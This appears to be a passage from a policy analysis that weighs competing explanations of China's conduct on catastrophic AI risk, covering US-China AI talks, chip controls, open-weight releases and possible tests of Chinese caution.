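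Trade disputes could also disrupt the dialogue. The first session took place within economic negotiations, and China threatened to retaliate against the latest chip restrictions in the week of the Shenzhen summit, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. The leaders still promised more cooperation on AI, so the dispute didn't immediately end the dialogue, whereas arms sales to Taiwan had ended the nuclear talks. But either government may still use the dialogue to bargain over chips.

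### Which facts separate the four views

Most of what China has officially done about catastrophic AI risk is consistent with every view of its nuclear record. The table compares the main facts with each view. The last column shows how someone who thinks the nuclear record is irrelevant would probably explain each fact.

| Conduct | Settled caution | Opportunism | Reaction to the United States | Explanation without the nuclear record |
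|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls for human control and UN rules | Fits | Fits | Fits | Diplomacy |
| 2024 statement on nuclear decisions | Fits | Fits | Fits | The leaders want to keep control |
| Compulsory tests of chatbots' answers | Partly fits | Fits | Says little | Fear of unrest |
| Open-weight releases | Counts against it | Fits | Partly fits, as an answer to chip controls | Competition between companies |
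| Espionage with Claude | Counts against it | Fits | Fits | Ordinary spying |
| Few orders for American chips | Says little | Partly fits | Fits | Industrial policy |

Open-weight releases and the espionage campaign are the most useful evidence for deciding between the views, and both count against the forecast that China would be cautious with AI in general. Neither refutes the narrower forecast that Chinese leaders would be careful about handing major decisions to machines but care much less about what companies publish or what hackers do with a foreign model.

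Opportunism fits nearly everything in the table, but that is weak evidence for it. China is still behind in AI, and a weaker country with almost any motive would ask for limits, copy the leader and try to reduce its dependence. Opportunism would lead to distinctive behavior only once China had caught up. If Chinese laboratories took the lead and Beijing then lost interest in the incident channel and in limits on military AI, opportunism would be the natural explanation.

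China has pushed harder to make its own chips as the United States has tightened its chip controls, which is the best evidence so far that China reacts to what the United States does. But the chip dispute is more about economic and military competition than safety. China has not followed Washington closely on safety, since it kept its rules for chatbots and kept calling for UN regulation while Trump was rejecting regulation. A period in which Washington relaxed its chip controls would be a better test of whether China reacts to the United States.

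If China gave up income, speed or secrecy for the sake of caution, that would be better evidence of how it would handle catastrophic AI risk than another declaration. Beijing could make companies test for dangerous abilities before they train larger models, block the release of an open-weight model that failed testing, or tell Washington about an embarrassing accident in a Chinese laboratory. If it did one of these while it was still behind the United States, a skeptic might say that it was only trying to win American concessions, but that would be much harder to argue if China asked for nothing in return.
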